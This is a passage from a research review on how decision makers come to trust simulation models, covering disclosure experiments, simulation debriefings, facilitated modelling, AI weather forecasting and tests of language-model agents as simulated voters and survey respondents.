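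Better-calibrated trust may not improve decisions, because people who know that a result is doubtful may have nothing better to use. Suppose a hospital uses a simulation to help decide each week whether to open its spare ward. The simulation is right in 90% of the 80 weeks when it shows high confidence and in 60% of the 20 weeks when it shows low confidence. A director who always follows it is right in 84 weeks. If the director relies on their own judgement in the low-confidence weeks and is right 60% of the time, the total is still 84. If they are right 80% of the time in those weeks, the total rises to 88.

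*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) cites evidence that ordinal displays, which rank uncertainty in steps instead of giving an exact figure, can better calibrate how people use a model. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* reports that decisions improved after a model was adjusted using prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities and weigh losses against gains.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested the effect of also telling people about a tool's weaknesses. In the study, 418 people in Britain judged 15 predictions by an AI that looks for skin cancer in images. With each prediction, they saw a score for how similar the image was to those the AI had learned from, which is roughly the information a validated range gives the user of a simulation. Five groups received different introductions to the AI. One introduction warned that slightly rotating or blurring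 an image could change the prediction a great deal. Only this introduction reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the AI's performance.

None of the introductions reliably affected the calibration of people's trust in the system as a whole. The set of images people saw mattered much more. Their calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, probably because they never learned which predictions were right.

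*When to Trust the Machine* (Hani, Margondai and colleagues, 2026) reports that full transparency reduced calibration error by 42.5% across 24 million simulated decisions. The decisions came from 24,000 software agents, which followed rules that the researchers had written for how trust changes. Agents without transparency learned almost nothing about the AI's reliability in 1,000 decisions, whereas the human operators in Lee and Moray's experiments adjusted their trust after one or two. Hani and colleagues say that experiments with people should now validate their results. Until then, the 42.5% is a finding about the simulated agents and should not be cited as one about people.

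### Choosing what to disclose

The table compares five things a modeller could disclose. The suggestions about attention and failure are based partly on judgement, because few experiments have compared these disclosures directly, and even fewer have used simulations.

| Disclosure | What it should correct | Evidence | Attention it takes | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Wrong ideas about what drives the result | Often improves understanding, but decisions much less | A lot | Detail hides a mistake, or users think they can do better |
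| Assumptions | Mistaking "what would happen if" for a forecast | Little direct evidence | Little for one assumption, a lot for fifty | The one that matters gets lost in the list |
| Uncertainty | Treating one number as exact | Can calibrate trust, but may not improve decisions | Little, if readers know what the range means | A narrow range leaves out errors in the model itself |
| Validated range | Using the model where nobody has checked it | A message about unusual cases helped people correct large errors | Little, if it appears beside the result | People stop noticing a warning that appears on everything |
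| Past errors | Judging the tool by its reputation or by one bad mistake | Showing results raised trust in a good algorithm | Little | A good record in ordinary years carries over to an unusual one |

A modeller deciding what to show a decision maker can ask whether it would look different to that person if the model were wrong. A diagram of the model looks equally convincing to the advice line's manager with or without the nurses' notes, but a nurse would see the difference immediately. The diagram can therefore help the nurse judge the model, but it may only impress the manager. A chart of past errors lets even someone who knows nothing about nursing tell a good model from a bad one, though only under conditions that have already occurred.

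A disclosure can raise trust without improving its calibration. A polished explanation, for example, may make people trust a result whether it is good or bad. The profit display in the bread shop also raised trust, but if the algorithm had been losing money, the same display would have shown the losses and probably lowered people's trust. Altintas and colleagues did not test the display with a bad algorithm, so this is only a prediction.

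Assumptions are most useful when the modeller states how much they change the answer. Suppose a hospital plan assumes that treating patients elsewhere will save 20,000 bed-days a year. If only half of that happens, the hospital will need another 10,000 bed-days, which at 92% occupancy means

10,000 / (365 × 0.92) ≈ 30 more beds

A board can use the sentence "if only half of this care moves, we will be 30 beds short" without understanding the rest of the model. The board would learn more about the model from an appendix of fifty assumptions, but probably less about the decision.

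Even a full explanation of a model's assumptions may not change how much people trust it, because they may base their trust on something else. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that gave residents a tool for calculating their carbon footprints. The residents valued the explanations of its data, calculations and limits, but these made little difference to their experience of the tool or their intention to use it. They trusted it largely because researchers, rather than a company, had made it.

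Decision makers should see a model's past errors alongside those of the alternative. Otherwise they may abandon the model even when it is better, as many of Dietvorst's participants did. A board that sees a bed forecast's typical error, for example, should also see the error from reusing last year's figure. The modeller should say which years the comparison covers, since a small error in ten ordinary years is weak evidence of how accurate the model would be in a pandemic.

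### How to choose and test a disclosure

The following procedure applies these findings to a single decision.

1. Find out what the decision maker gets wrong. Ask what they think the result means, what they would use it for and what would change their mind. If they are ignoring the model because of a deadline or a fear of blame, no disclosure about the model is likely to help.
2. Choose the disclosure that addresses that mistake. Someone who mistakes a scenario for a forecast needs the assumption behind it, while someone who dismisses the model because of one old error needs its track record.
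3. Show the structure to people who know the real system, such as the nurses, and give the decision maker a short account of what they found.
4. Ask the decision maker for an estimate before showing the result. This step seems to have protected people in the third apartment experiment, although it takes time and may make them cling to their own figure.
5. Put the disclosure next to the number, in words that say what to do about it. "Not checked above 28 calls an hour; run a trial before relying on this" is more useful than "see appendix for limitations".
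6. Test it on both sound and faulty results before using it for a real decision.

Without faulty results, the test could not expose a disclosure that simply makes people accept everything. The organisers can randomly give some managers briefings with the disclosure and others the same briefings without it. If *S* is the share of sound results that managers act on and *F* the share of faulty ones, then

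improvement = (*S* − *F*) with the disclosure − (*S* − *F*) without it

Suppose managers without the disclosure act on 80% of sound results and 60% of faulty ones. If the disclosure changes these figures to 80% and 40%, the gap between them widens by 20 percentage points, which is the improvement. If it changes them to 90% and 70%, the improvement is zero, because managers are more willing to act but no better at telling sound results from faulty ones. The organisers should still look at the two figures separately, because a disclosure that led managers to reject many more sound results might not be worthwhile.

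Reliably detecting an improvement of 20 points takes about 630 independent judgements. A hospital that asks 12 managers to judge 20 briefings each gets only 240, which leaves a margin of error of about 23 points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because one manager's 20 judgements are not independent. A small organisation can therefore detect only very large effects this way.

As a quick check of whether managers have understood the disclosure, the modeller can ask each of them after the briefing to write down whether the plan lies inside the range over which someone has checked the model, and what they would do if the result were wrong. If most of them get the first question wrong, the disclosure has failed, and no statistical test is needed to show it. Correct answers are less conclusive, since people can repeat a warning and still ignore it.

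Where that happens, changing the procedure may work better than rewording the warning. The modeller could set the advice line's program to print waiting times for more than 28 calls an hour only after the manager records a plan for a trial or a reason for skipping it. The manager might resent this and type "n/a" as the reason, so someone would have to read the reasons.

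## Building understanding through practice, debriefing and work with modellers

People seem to learn little from diagrams of a model unless they also use the model and discuss it with someone. A team in Lisbon has run several experiments to find out what kind of help people need.

### Guided exploration and debriefing

In a supply chain, a small change in what customers buy can cause much larger swings in orders further up, which is known as the bullwhip effect. A shop that sells 110 crates one week instead of 100 might order 120 to rebuild its stock, and its wholesaler might respond by ordering 140. Capelo and Silva (2020), in *Optimising the Learning Potential of Simulations Through Structural Transparency and Exploratory Guidance*, asked people to investigate this effect with a simulator. Those who could see the model's structure and had guidance on how to explore it understood the model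 better. Guidance helped people understand both the structure and the behaviour of the chain, while showing them the model's structure without guidance helped less. Kopainsky and Alessi (2015), in *Effects of structural transparency in system dynamics simulators on performance and understanding*, likewise found exploration more useful than diagrams.

Capelo, Pereira and Dias (2021), in *Teaching the dynamics of the growth of a business venture*, tried debriefing, a guided discussion of what happened in a simulation run. Their 45 graduate students each managed a simulated company that pays for energy-saving work in customers' buildings and recovers its money from the savings. Over ten simulated years, students decided how many staff to employ and how to divide staff time between tasks such as finding customers and carrying out projects. The company could not grow with too few staff, but employing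 too many used up its cash before the revenue arrived.

Students in one class saw only the controls and results, and did three runs in a row. Students in the other class had a lecture on reading the model's diagrams and then saw the diagrams on screen. After their first run, they had a structural debriefing, in which an instructor took them through the model's variables and connections for about 40 minutes. After their second, they had a behavioural debriefing, in which they discussed for about an hour how the structure and their own decisions produced the company's behaviour over time. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1, measured against reference values.

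| Run | Help the open class had received | Understanding: closed class | Understanding: open class | Performance: closed class | Performance: open class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lecture and diagrams | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Also the structural debriefing | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Also the behavioural debriefing | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The diagrams made no visible difference in the first run. By the third, the classes' performance differed by about 1.6 standard deviations, a very large effect. The two debriefings also seemed to teach different things. Students got better at moving customers through the stages of a sale after the structural debriefing, but learned to match hiring to growth only after the behavioural one. Both classes learned the value of keeping experienced staff just by playing.

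It is less clear whether discussion caused the improvement. The open class had 100 more minutes with an instructor, who explained how to get through the early years of losses and how to find customers cheaply. Some of this was advice on how to win, which might have helped the closed class just as much without diagrams. Capelo and colleagues also inferred understanding from students' decisions, such as how many people they employed, so the two scores partly measure the same thing. They did not randomly assign students to the classes or test their prior knowledge.

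In *Performance Effects of Structural and Behavioural Debriefings in Transparent Simulations* (Capelo, Pereira and Ferreira Dias, 2020), the team tested the stages separately and confirmed three of six hypotheses. Adding a structural debriefing to an open model improved performance, and adding a behavioural debriefing improved both performance and understanding. Given three stages of help and two outcomes, the unconfirmed hypotheses were presumably that an open model alone would improve performance, that it would improve understanding, and that a structural debriefing would improve understanding. *Expanding model transparency and learning potential through structural and behavioural debriefings* (Capelo, Pereira and Dias, 2025) reports the same three confirmed hypotheses out of six. Since the two papers come from one team and may share participants, they should not count as independent confirmations.

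### From students to senior decision makers

Hospital board members would probably find it as hard as the students did to predict how a system will behave from a diagram of its parts. It therefore makes sense to let board members run a simulation before anyone explains it, and to spend at least as long on its behaviour as on its structure.

The effect is unlikely to be the same size among senior managers. The students spent roughly three hours on the runs and debriefings, which few boards will do, and the task counted towards their course. Senior managers know the real system, so they may notice omissions that no student could, but they may be less willing to risk a bad guess in front of their staff. Hebles, Rossel and Yániz, in *Team learning*, studied debriefing among 112 people in 23 working teams in Chile and found that its quality depended on the facilitator. They assessed the discussions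 but not the decisions that followed.

A more serious problem is that the simulator itself marked the students' work. A student did well by earning money in the simulated company, whether or not a real energy company would behave that way. This is a sensible way to teach a subject from a model that teachers already accept. But a decision maker also has to judge whether the model is right, and a manager who becomes good at running a faulty simulation may trust it more. Practice for decision makers therefore has to include cases where the simulation is wrong.

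### How trust forms during a study

Practice usually comes late in a study, when people have already formed opinions about the model and whoever built it. Harper and colleagues describe trust as forming among the modeller, the model and the stakeholders, who include the decision maker and others with an interest in the result. If the study goes well, these relationships lead to "epistemic trust", trust in the knowledge the study has produced, and stakeholders become willing to act on that knowledge.

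Before there is a model to judge, stakeholders judge the modeller. They need to see that the modeller has understood their problem. A modeller can lose their trust at this stage by answering the wrong question. For example, a hospital may ask how many emergency doctors it needs when its patients are actually waiting for beds on the wards, and even a perfect simulation of the doctors would not help. The simulation researcher Balci counts answering the wrong question as a separate kind of error from rejecting a result that is accurate enough or accepting one that is not.

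The modeller then drafts a conceptual model, a plan of what to include and leave out. Showing the draft to staff and correcting it builds trust and usually improves the model too. Deciding how much detail to include is harder. Simple models are easier for experts to check, but Harper and colleagues cite research in which simplifications made decision makers sceptical. They also cite an argument that people trust detailed models more because they want to see their own concerns represented. A modeller could therefore win trust by adding detail that makes the model harder to test.

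Stakeholders don't see most of the work done during coding and validation. The modeller needs to establish that the model is good enough before asking anyone else to trust it, and to document the tests so that others can check them. Harper and colleagues mention a case at Ford in which missing documentation made people less confident in a simulation's accuracy.

A study of models used in government found that people decide whether to accept a model partly by whether its results arrive in time for the decision, whether it can answer the new questions that follow, and whether the results match their expectations. Validity was the criterion they mentioned most. Agreement with expectations is the most dangerous criterion, because it leads people to accept models that confirm what they already believe.

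Whether decision makers act on a simulation's results also depends on their organisation. A study of a simulation tool in the NHS found that training, continuing support and a local champion encouraged people to use it. These measures would help keep a tool in use through its first months regardless of its quality.

People judge a modeller's ability and integrity quickly but take longer to judge their goodwill. Trust and distrust both tend to reinforce themselves. A board that liked the modeller at the first meeting may interpret every later chart favourably, so its trust could keep growing without any new evidence about the model.

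The account draws together research from several fields, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Harper, Mustafee and Yearworth (2022), in *The Issue of Trust and Implementation of Results*, applied it to four healthcare studies and found that all four had involved stakeholders closely. But they chose studies that reported success, so they could not tell whether unsuccessful ones had involved stakeholders just as closely. In one of the four, a researcher worked inside the organisation and built the model with its staff, but poor data limited how well anyone could check it. Harper and colleagues acknowledge a warning that modellers should not simply maximise trust, but reply that a study meant to change healthcare needs to manage trust actively. That is reasonable only if the modeller is also willing to lower trust.

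### Building the model together

In facilitated modelling, decision makers and staff take part in the whole study, and the modeller leads the discussion as well as doing the technical work. Researchers have developed several versions for healthcare. SimLean produces simple simulations quickly to keep busy staff interested. PartiSim has six stages, from defining the problem to acting on the results.

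An experiment by Monks and colleagues, which Harper and colleagues describe, found that people learn both while building a model and while experimenting with it. They were best at applying what they had learned to new problems when they had enough time for both. This is some of the better evidence for involvement, because other findings are harder to interpret. For example, published studies that describe how they involved clients are more likely to report that the clients acted on the results, but researchers whose clients acted may have more to write about those clients.

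Involving people in building a model can improve the model as well as their understanding of it. A nurse helping to build the advice line's simulation would probably have noticed the missing notes at the start. But this approach takes longer, inexperienced modellers may run it badly, and participants may struggle to agree.

People may also come to trust a model because they helped to make it. Take the hospital with 182,500 bed-days a year, which needs 543 beds at 92% occupancy. In a workshop, its managers agree to assume that stays will become 10% shorter. The calculation becomes

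0.9 × 182,500 / (365 × 0.92) ≈ 489 beds

The saving of 54 beds comes entirely from the managers' own assumption, which the model has only converted into beds. When they see this figure, they may nevertheless feel that the model has confirmed their plan. They may also be reluctant to hear that the model is wrong after spending three afternoons on it.

None of the studies that Harper and colleagues discuss tested whether people over-trust models they helped to build, so this danger is plausible but unmeasured. Researchers could test it by having some groups help to build a sound model and others a subtly faulty one, then comparing their trust with that of people who only saw the results. Meanwhile, some precautions take little effort. The modeller can list every assumption that came from the group and show the result with each one removed in turn. Someone who took no part in the workshops can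 review the model. The group can also agree, before the first run, what evidence would make them abandon an assumption.

### Trusting the people instead of the model

All this takes time, and a busy decision maker might reasonably prefer to rely on good modellers and a sound process. *Can We Learn From Trust in Simulation to Gain Trust in AI?* (2024), in *Ergonomics in Design*, recommends a shift from trust in the model towards trust in the result, and argues that trust depends mainly on relationships, not just on how mature the technology is. A board that took this view would ask who produced and who checked a projection and leave the equations to them, much as patients take drugs whose chemistry they don't understand.

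Chaudhari, Rebentisch and Rhodes, in *Confidence in Models and Simulations*, suggest why this might work. They propose that a modeller's competence, benevolence and integrity affect how accurate, capable and usable the model is. If so, evidence about the modeller is also evidence about the model. They reviewed published research and interviewed 20 engineers and managers at a car maker, but left their hypothesis for others to test.

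But the board then has to judge the modeller. *Trust and AI* (Kaminski, 2023) lists simply listening to experts among approaches that are too simple. In Schwarzburg and colleagues' survey, confidence was related more closely to the modeller's integrity than to competence. The *Columbia* managers did listen to an expert, the tile specialist, but the fatal damage lay outside his field. Lee and See argue that people form trust through analogy and feeling as well as analysis. A board that knows nothing about the model has less to analyse, so it will probably depend more on the other two.

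Some evidence about people and process is still much better than the rest. Suppose half of the models a board sees are good. If modellers give a confident briefing for 90% of good models and 80% of bad ones, then a confident briefing raises the chance that the model is good only from 50% to 53%:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53

If half of all models are good, and outside reviewers approve 90% of the good ones but only 30% of the bad ones, an approved model has a 75% chance of being good. These figures are invented, but they show why a board should look for evidence that good modellers can produce more easily than bad ones. An independent review or a published record of past forecasts is far better evidence than a fluent presentation.

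Decision makers can therefore leave the equations to others, but they still have to judge whether the result fits their decision. An honest and skilled modeller built the advice line's simulation for 20 to 28 calls an hour. If the manager later uses it to plan for 36 without telling anyone, the modeller's honesty and skill will not help. This is also the best argument for judging each result separately instead of trusting the model as a whole, since each result comes with particular conditions and the manager can accept one while doubting the next.

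### A session for one decision

The plan below is for a two-hour session in which a decision maker, the modeller and one or two people who do the work examine a simulation together. It uses the advice line, whose four nurses can handle 40 calls an hour between them if the model is right. Nobody has tested the plan as a whole.

1. **Predict (15 minutes).** Each person writes down, alone, the average wait they expect at 20, 28 and 36 calls an hour, and what result would change their decision.
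2. **Run (20 minutes).** They run the simulation themselves, changing one input at a time. It gives average waits of about 30 seconds, 2 minutes and 12 minutes.
3. **Compare (30 minutes).** They compare the results with their predictions and then with the line's real records, which stop at 28 calls an hour. The modeller explains why the last eight calls add so much more waiting than the eight before them. The nurses then go through the list of tasks in the model and point out anything missing.
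4. **Break the model (30 minutes).** They push the simulation until its results become absurd, and then look for a fault that the modeller has hidden in a second version.
5. **Discuss its limits (25 minutes).** Each person writes down what the simulation may and may not be used for. They compare their answers with the modeller's record and settle any differences before they discuss the decision.

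At 44 calls an hour, four more calls arrive each hour than the nurses can answer, so the queue keeps growing. If the group simulates one day, the average wait will be a little over an hour. If they simulate a week, it will be more than eight hours. The program reports an average in both cases, but it now depends mostly on how long they ran the simulation. By the end of the week, simulated callers are waiting about 17 hours, which makes it obvious that nobody in the model ever hangs up. The manager is likely to remember this omission better than if they had only read it in a list of exclusions.

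The hidden fault should be harder to spot. For example, the modeller might remove one nurse from the night shift and let the group compare the two versions hour by hour. The precautions for practice briefings with planted errors apply here too. If nobody finds the fault, the group learns that it can't rely on noticing one in a real briefing.

Some of these steps have more support than others. Capelo and colleagues review earlier research in which people who received help only before using a simulator did poorly, which is a reason to explain the model after the first run. In another study they cite, students who reflected on a simulation individually improved more than those who reflected in a group, so people should write down their thoughts before discussing them. The suggestion to break the model on purpose is based on reasoning rather than an experiment.

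Someone other than the modeller should lead the session, because participants may be too polite to criticise a model when its builder is running the meeting. The organisers can judge the session by whether participants' lists of permitted uses match the record more closely afterwards, rather than by whether participants feel more confident.

### After the tool has visibly failed

If a hospital follows a simulation's recommendation to keep its spare ward closed over a bank holiday, and patients spend the weekend on trolleys in a corridor, staff will remember it for years. Experiments with machine operators suggest that trust falls sharply after a fault and recovers after a period without one. However, research on simulation studies covers building trust much more than repairing it, so the following steps are mostly a matter of judgement.

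The modeller should first tell everyone who uses the simulation what happened and which uses to suspend. If the cause is still unknown, they may need to suspend all uses. Trying to reassure people is risky because the modeller does not yet know whether reassurance is justified.

The next step is to find out whether the tool failed at all, since a sound forecast will sometimes miss. If a tool gives ten ranges, each of which should contain the true figure 80% of the time, four or more will miss by chance about 12% of the time, and five or more about 3%. It is best to agree in advance how many misses will lead to an investigation. Otherwise, people who already dislike the tool will want one after the first miss, and people who like it may never want one. A single miss can still justify an investigation if it did serious harm or was much larger than the model allowed for.

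If something did go wrong, the remedy depends on the cause. The modeller can correct a coding mistake or an outdated input. If someone used the simulation outside its validated range, the procedure that allowed it needs to change, but the model may not. Suppose the modeller in this case finds that the simulation assumes patients go home at the usual rate on bank holidays, when few do. The hospital can then stop using it for holiday weeks but keep using it for ordinary ones, where that assumption does no harm.

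The modeller should also rerun earlier decisions with the corrected version and publish the differences. A director can judge how far to lower their trust from a statement such as "The fault changed our recommendation in 6 of the last 100 weeks, all of them holidays", but not from an apology. It is most important to tell the director about any affected decision that the hospital can still reverse.

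Trust should return only as evidence accumulates, and a short run of successes is weaker evidence than it feels. After *n* weeks without a failure, the highest failure rate still consistent with the record, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Ten good weeks rule out only failure rates above about 26%, and 30 good weeks rule out those above about 10%. England normally has eight bank holidays a year, so the hospital would wait more than a year for ten good holiday weeks. The modeller can get evidence sooner by testing the corrected simulation on past holidays that were not used to correct it. Until then, the manager on duty can make the holiday decision without the simulation and record what it would have recommended.

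## Simulations that even their builders cannot fully explain

The modeller who investigated the spare ward's bank holiday failure could find the faulty assumption because somebody had written it into the program. A simulation that has learned its behaviour from data may not contain a written assumption to find. Training a neural network means adjusting millions or billions of numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples, and none of those numbers can be read as a reason. This is why Sheridan thought it essentially impossible to understand how a deep network reached a decision.

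Since he wrote that in 2019, researchers have learned to recognise some of the concepts that a network represents internally, and they can sometimes trace the main steps behind a single answer. They still cannot fully explain how any large network works, so a decision maker who asks for the mechanism will get only part of it at most. The experiments with apartment prices and bread orders suggest that even a complete formula might not help much.

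People therefore need a reason to trust such a simulation other than understanding how it works. Weather forecasters can compare a forecast with the weather a few days later, but officials who simulate an untried policy cannot make that comparison.

### AI weather forecasts

Conventional weather models calculate the movement of air, heat and moisture from the laws of physics. AI models learn from decades of records how the atmosphere usually changes from one state to the next, then use those patterns to forecast one step at a time.

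Such simulations can be very accurate. By early September 2026, Google DeepMind's model had predicted that year's hurricane tracks more accurately than any other publicly available model and the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, according to *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026). It had also beaten the official forecasts in 2025. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) describes the model's success with Hurricane Isaias in October 2026. Conventional models at first predicted that the storm would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, but DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle.

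The Hurricane Center began using DeepMind's model in its official forecasts in 2025, although new models usually take years to refine. Moving quickly was probably safe because its forecasters consult several models and soon learn which was right. But the model's track record can't be generalized to all AI models. In *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026), Lowry warns that other AI hurricane models differ from DeepMind's.

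A single storm is also weak evidence, but daily forecasts provide much more. If a new model and the old one were equally good, the new one would give the better forecast on at least 60 of 100 days only about 3% of the time. That calculation treats the days as independent, but successive days often share the same weather, so forecasters would need more than 100 days. They can still collect enough in a year or two.

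Germany's weather service made such comparisons before it adopted an AI model. *AICON* (2026) reports that its forecasters compared the new model with others almost every day, partly to learn its properties and build trust in it. They judged its rain forecasts as good as those of the service's physics-based model, and noticed that, like other models, it sometimes underestimated the heaviest rain. Sheridan and Hennessy expected this kind of regular feedback to make trust more appropriate. However, the service published no measurements of the forecasters' judgements, so it is unclear how closely their trust matched the model's accuracy.

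Forecasters also care about whether a forecast looks like real weather, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), which describes the AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A forecast can be accurate without looking realistic. *WP-MIP* (2026), a comparison organised by the World Meteorological Organization, found that AI systems give highly accurate ten-day forecasts but smooth the weather in physically unrealistic ways.

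Smoothing can improve a forecast's score. Suppose a storm will bring gusts of 100 km/h to one of two towns, with equal chances, and leave the other calm. A forecast that picks one town is perfect half the time and wrong by 100 km/h in both towns the other half, so its squared errors add up to 10,000 on average. A forecast of 50 km/h for both towns is always wrong by 50 km/h in each, so its squared errors add up to only 5,000. The second forecast has half the squared error, but it describes weather that neither town will have, and officials might not issue a warning for it. Forecasters who compare models every day may notice this smoothing even though they cannot say where in the network it comes from.

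A weather model's accuracy on ordinary days reveals little about how well it predicts rare weather. In January 2025, the European centre's machine-learning model predicted a record snowstorm on the US Gulf Coast ten days ahead, earlier than the centre's physics-based model, although its training records held nothing comparable. But the developers selected this case to support trust in the model, and one success cannot show how many rare storms it would miss.

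Researchers can also test whether a model behaves as physics requires without examining its internal workings. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) gave four AI models perfect information about one variable, such as temperature, partway through a 60-day forecast. Temperature, wind and pressure affect one another in the atmosphere, so a model that has learned those links should also improve its predictions of the other variables. Two of the models improved them in a sensible way, even in the tropics, where scientists had long assumed that such corrections mostly fail. Such a test offers some protection in unfamiliar weather, where the model has no track record, because the relationship it checks should still hold.

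### How a simulation with language-model agents runs

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can simulate people. *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents* (2026) used this method to study support for a transport policy in Germany. The researchers created 514 agents, each with 57 attributes taken from a real survey respondent, including age, income and views on the environment.

In each round, the program sent the language model an agent's description, its earlier answers, and the latest results for its state and the whole country. It then prompted the model to estimate to what extent the agent would vote for a party that supported the policy. The new answers changed the totals used in the next round. In a second version, the researchers added ten events, some favourable to the policy and some not, to see how support would shift.

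*WhatIf* (2026) simulated 12,278 people at an outdoor graduation ceremony so that emergency planners could explore what might go wrong. A language model chose each agent's destination, and ordinary code moved the agent across a map.

Older simulations of crowds and populations use rules that a modeller has written, such as "leave by the nearest exit". *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) points out that modellers must then anticipate everything that might affect people's decisions. A language model has learned a great deal about how people behave, so it may produce a reaction that no modeller thought of, but nobody can read the rule behind that reaction.

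Asking the agents to explain themselves does not necessarily make up for this. A planner can ask a simulated commuter why she opposes the policy and get a fluent answer about her drive to work, but that answer is more output from the same language model and need not describe how the model produced her vote. Sheridan expected people to come to trust intelligent automation more and more the way they trust another person, and a simulated commuter with a name and a complaint seems likely to encourage that.

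Officials see the results only of the policy they choose, so they cannot check a simulation's predictions for other policies the way forecasters can check theirs against the weather. *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026) reports that, in simulation, policies designed by language-model agents led to 34.0% fewer deaths than actually occurred. If the simulation tends to underestimate deaths, some of that reduction is an error, and its size cannot be measured because no state followed those policies.

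Many researchers have settled for weaker checks. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) cites a review by Larooij and Törnberg in which 15 of 35 studies relied solely on subjective validation, such as asking people whether the agents seemed believable.

### How closely simulated people match real ones

Stricter tests compare simulated answers with those of real people. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made "digital twins" of individual Americans by giving a language model each person's answers to 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. The twins were 75% accurate, measured by how close their answers came to the real person's on each scale.

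That is less impressive than it sounds, because random answers were 63% accurate. Agents given only 14 demographic facts, such as age and religion, did about as well as the full twins. The extra detail made the twins better at predicting who would answer higher or lower than others, but the correlation was still only about 0.2.

An earlier study of digital twins reported 85% accuracy, after dividing by how consistently people repeat their own answers. For the people in Peng and colleagues' studies, that consistency was 81.7% on a different set of tasks. The same calculation gives

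twins: 0.748 / 0.817 ≈ 92%

random answers: 0.629 / 0.817 ≈ 77%

The two studies used different questions, so the 77% does not apply to the earlier result. But anyone told that simulated citizens are "92% accurate" should still ask how accurate guessing would have been.

Elections make a cleaner test, because officials count the votes and forecasters can publish predictions before anyone knows the result. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes a simulation of 1,000 voters in each of 14 states, using a recent OpenAI model, GPT-6-sol. The simulation's forecasts from five weeks before the vote typically missed the margin by 8.3 points and picked the winner in 9 of the 14 races. Polling averages from the same day missed by 6.4 points and picked 10 winners. The simulation did only slightly worse than the polls, in just 14 races from one election,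 so the result doesn't justify calling the simulated voters useless.

Simulated respondents do worse on less familiar questions. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns), which reports another test by the same firm, found that they came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or lower-profile questions. Increasing the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. With real people chosen at random, the same increase would cut the margin of error from about 4.4 points to 1.4. Simulated people share the faults of one language model, so decision makers can infer almost nothing about accuracy from the fact that a simulation used 5,000 of them.

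Simulating individuals may even reduce accuracy. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that agents with demographic descriptions had three times the error of asking the language model how the public as a whole would answer. Prolific recruits people for surveys and Verasight sells surveys, so both compete with simulated respondents and have a reason to find fault with them. Peng and colleagues, most of whom work at a business school, had less reason to do so but also found serious faults.

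Errors for particular groups are hard to correct because their direction varies. Verasight's simulated voters understated the differences between groups, while those in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) exaggerated them. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) found that the direction depended on the topic. In that study, when three leading models answered for groups defined by traits such as income, education and race, they were less accurate than if they had given every group the survey's overall average. The answers were least accurate for disadvantaged groups, whom social policies often aim to help.

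### Realistic answers and wrong effects

An official who is considering a policy needs to know what it would change, and a simulation can get people's answers nearly right while getting this wrong. Consider an offer of money to anyone who gets vaccinated, with these invented results:

| | Vaccinated without the offer | Vaccinated with it | Effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 75% | 80% | 5 points |
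| Simulation A | 77% | 77% | None |
| Simulation B | 55% | 60% | 5 points |

Simulation A is never wrong by more than three points, yet it would lead the official to drop a policy that works. Simulation B is wrong by 20 points both times, but its errors cancel out, so its estimate of the effect is exactly right.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) compared three language models with simple regressions, using data from an experiment on 11 ways of influencing people's views and actions on climate change, with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as the regressions, but their estimates of the effects were wrong by about 9 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. When Li and Ji chose the instructions that made the models' answers most realistic, the error in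 the estimated effects grew in 8 of 9 cases. The comparison somewhat favors the regressions, because they could learn from real data on the same outcomes, which nobody has for an untried policy.

The simulated people's actions matched their beliefs too closely. Belief in climate change correlated only weakly with taking action among real participants (0.11), but more strongly in one model's simulated answers (0.39). An official who relied on the simulated answers might expect a persuasive campaign to change people's behavior when it would mostly change their beliefs.

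*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) simulated two real vaccination trials. In the Swedish trial, an offer of 200 kronor raised the vaccination rate by 4.7 percentage points among participants set aside to test the models. Four language models trained on related trials and surveys estimated the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

These differences would matter to anyone with a budget. If a share *b* of people would get vaccinated anyway, the offer persuades a further share *e*, and everyone vaccinated receives the money, then

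cost per extra vaccination = 200 × (*b* + *e*) / *e*

With *b* at 75%, the real effect gives a cost of about 3,400 kronor. An effect of 8 points would give 2,075, and one of 20 points 950. An official could immediately reject the 45-point estimate, because it would mean vaccinating 120% of the population, but the estimates of 8 and 20 points look reasonable.

Training the models on a small pilot sample from the trial brought their simulated vaccination rates close to the real ones, but their estimates of the treatment effects mostly followed the pilot's, including its chance errors. In Sweden, the payment's effect was 1.6 points in the pilot, and models trained only on the pilot estimated it at 1.6 to 2.8 points. Across all the treatments, these models' errors were no easier to distinguish from chance than those of a forecast that no treatment would work.

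Both studies used older or small language models, so newer ones may do better. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) provides some support for this. It compared AI forecasts with 3,068 results from 39 economics papers and found small errors across a range of policies and settings. More capable models appeared to do better. But those models forecast the effects directly from descriptions of the research, without simulating people. An official with a strong model might learn more from its direct forecast than from a simulation of thousands of agents, and should at least compare the two.

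### Luo, Arora and Guirado's preconditions

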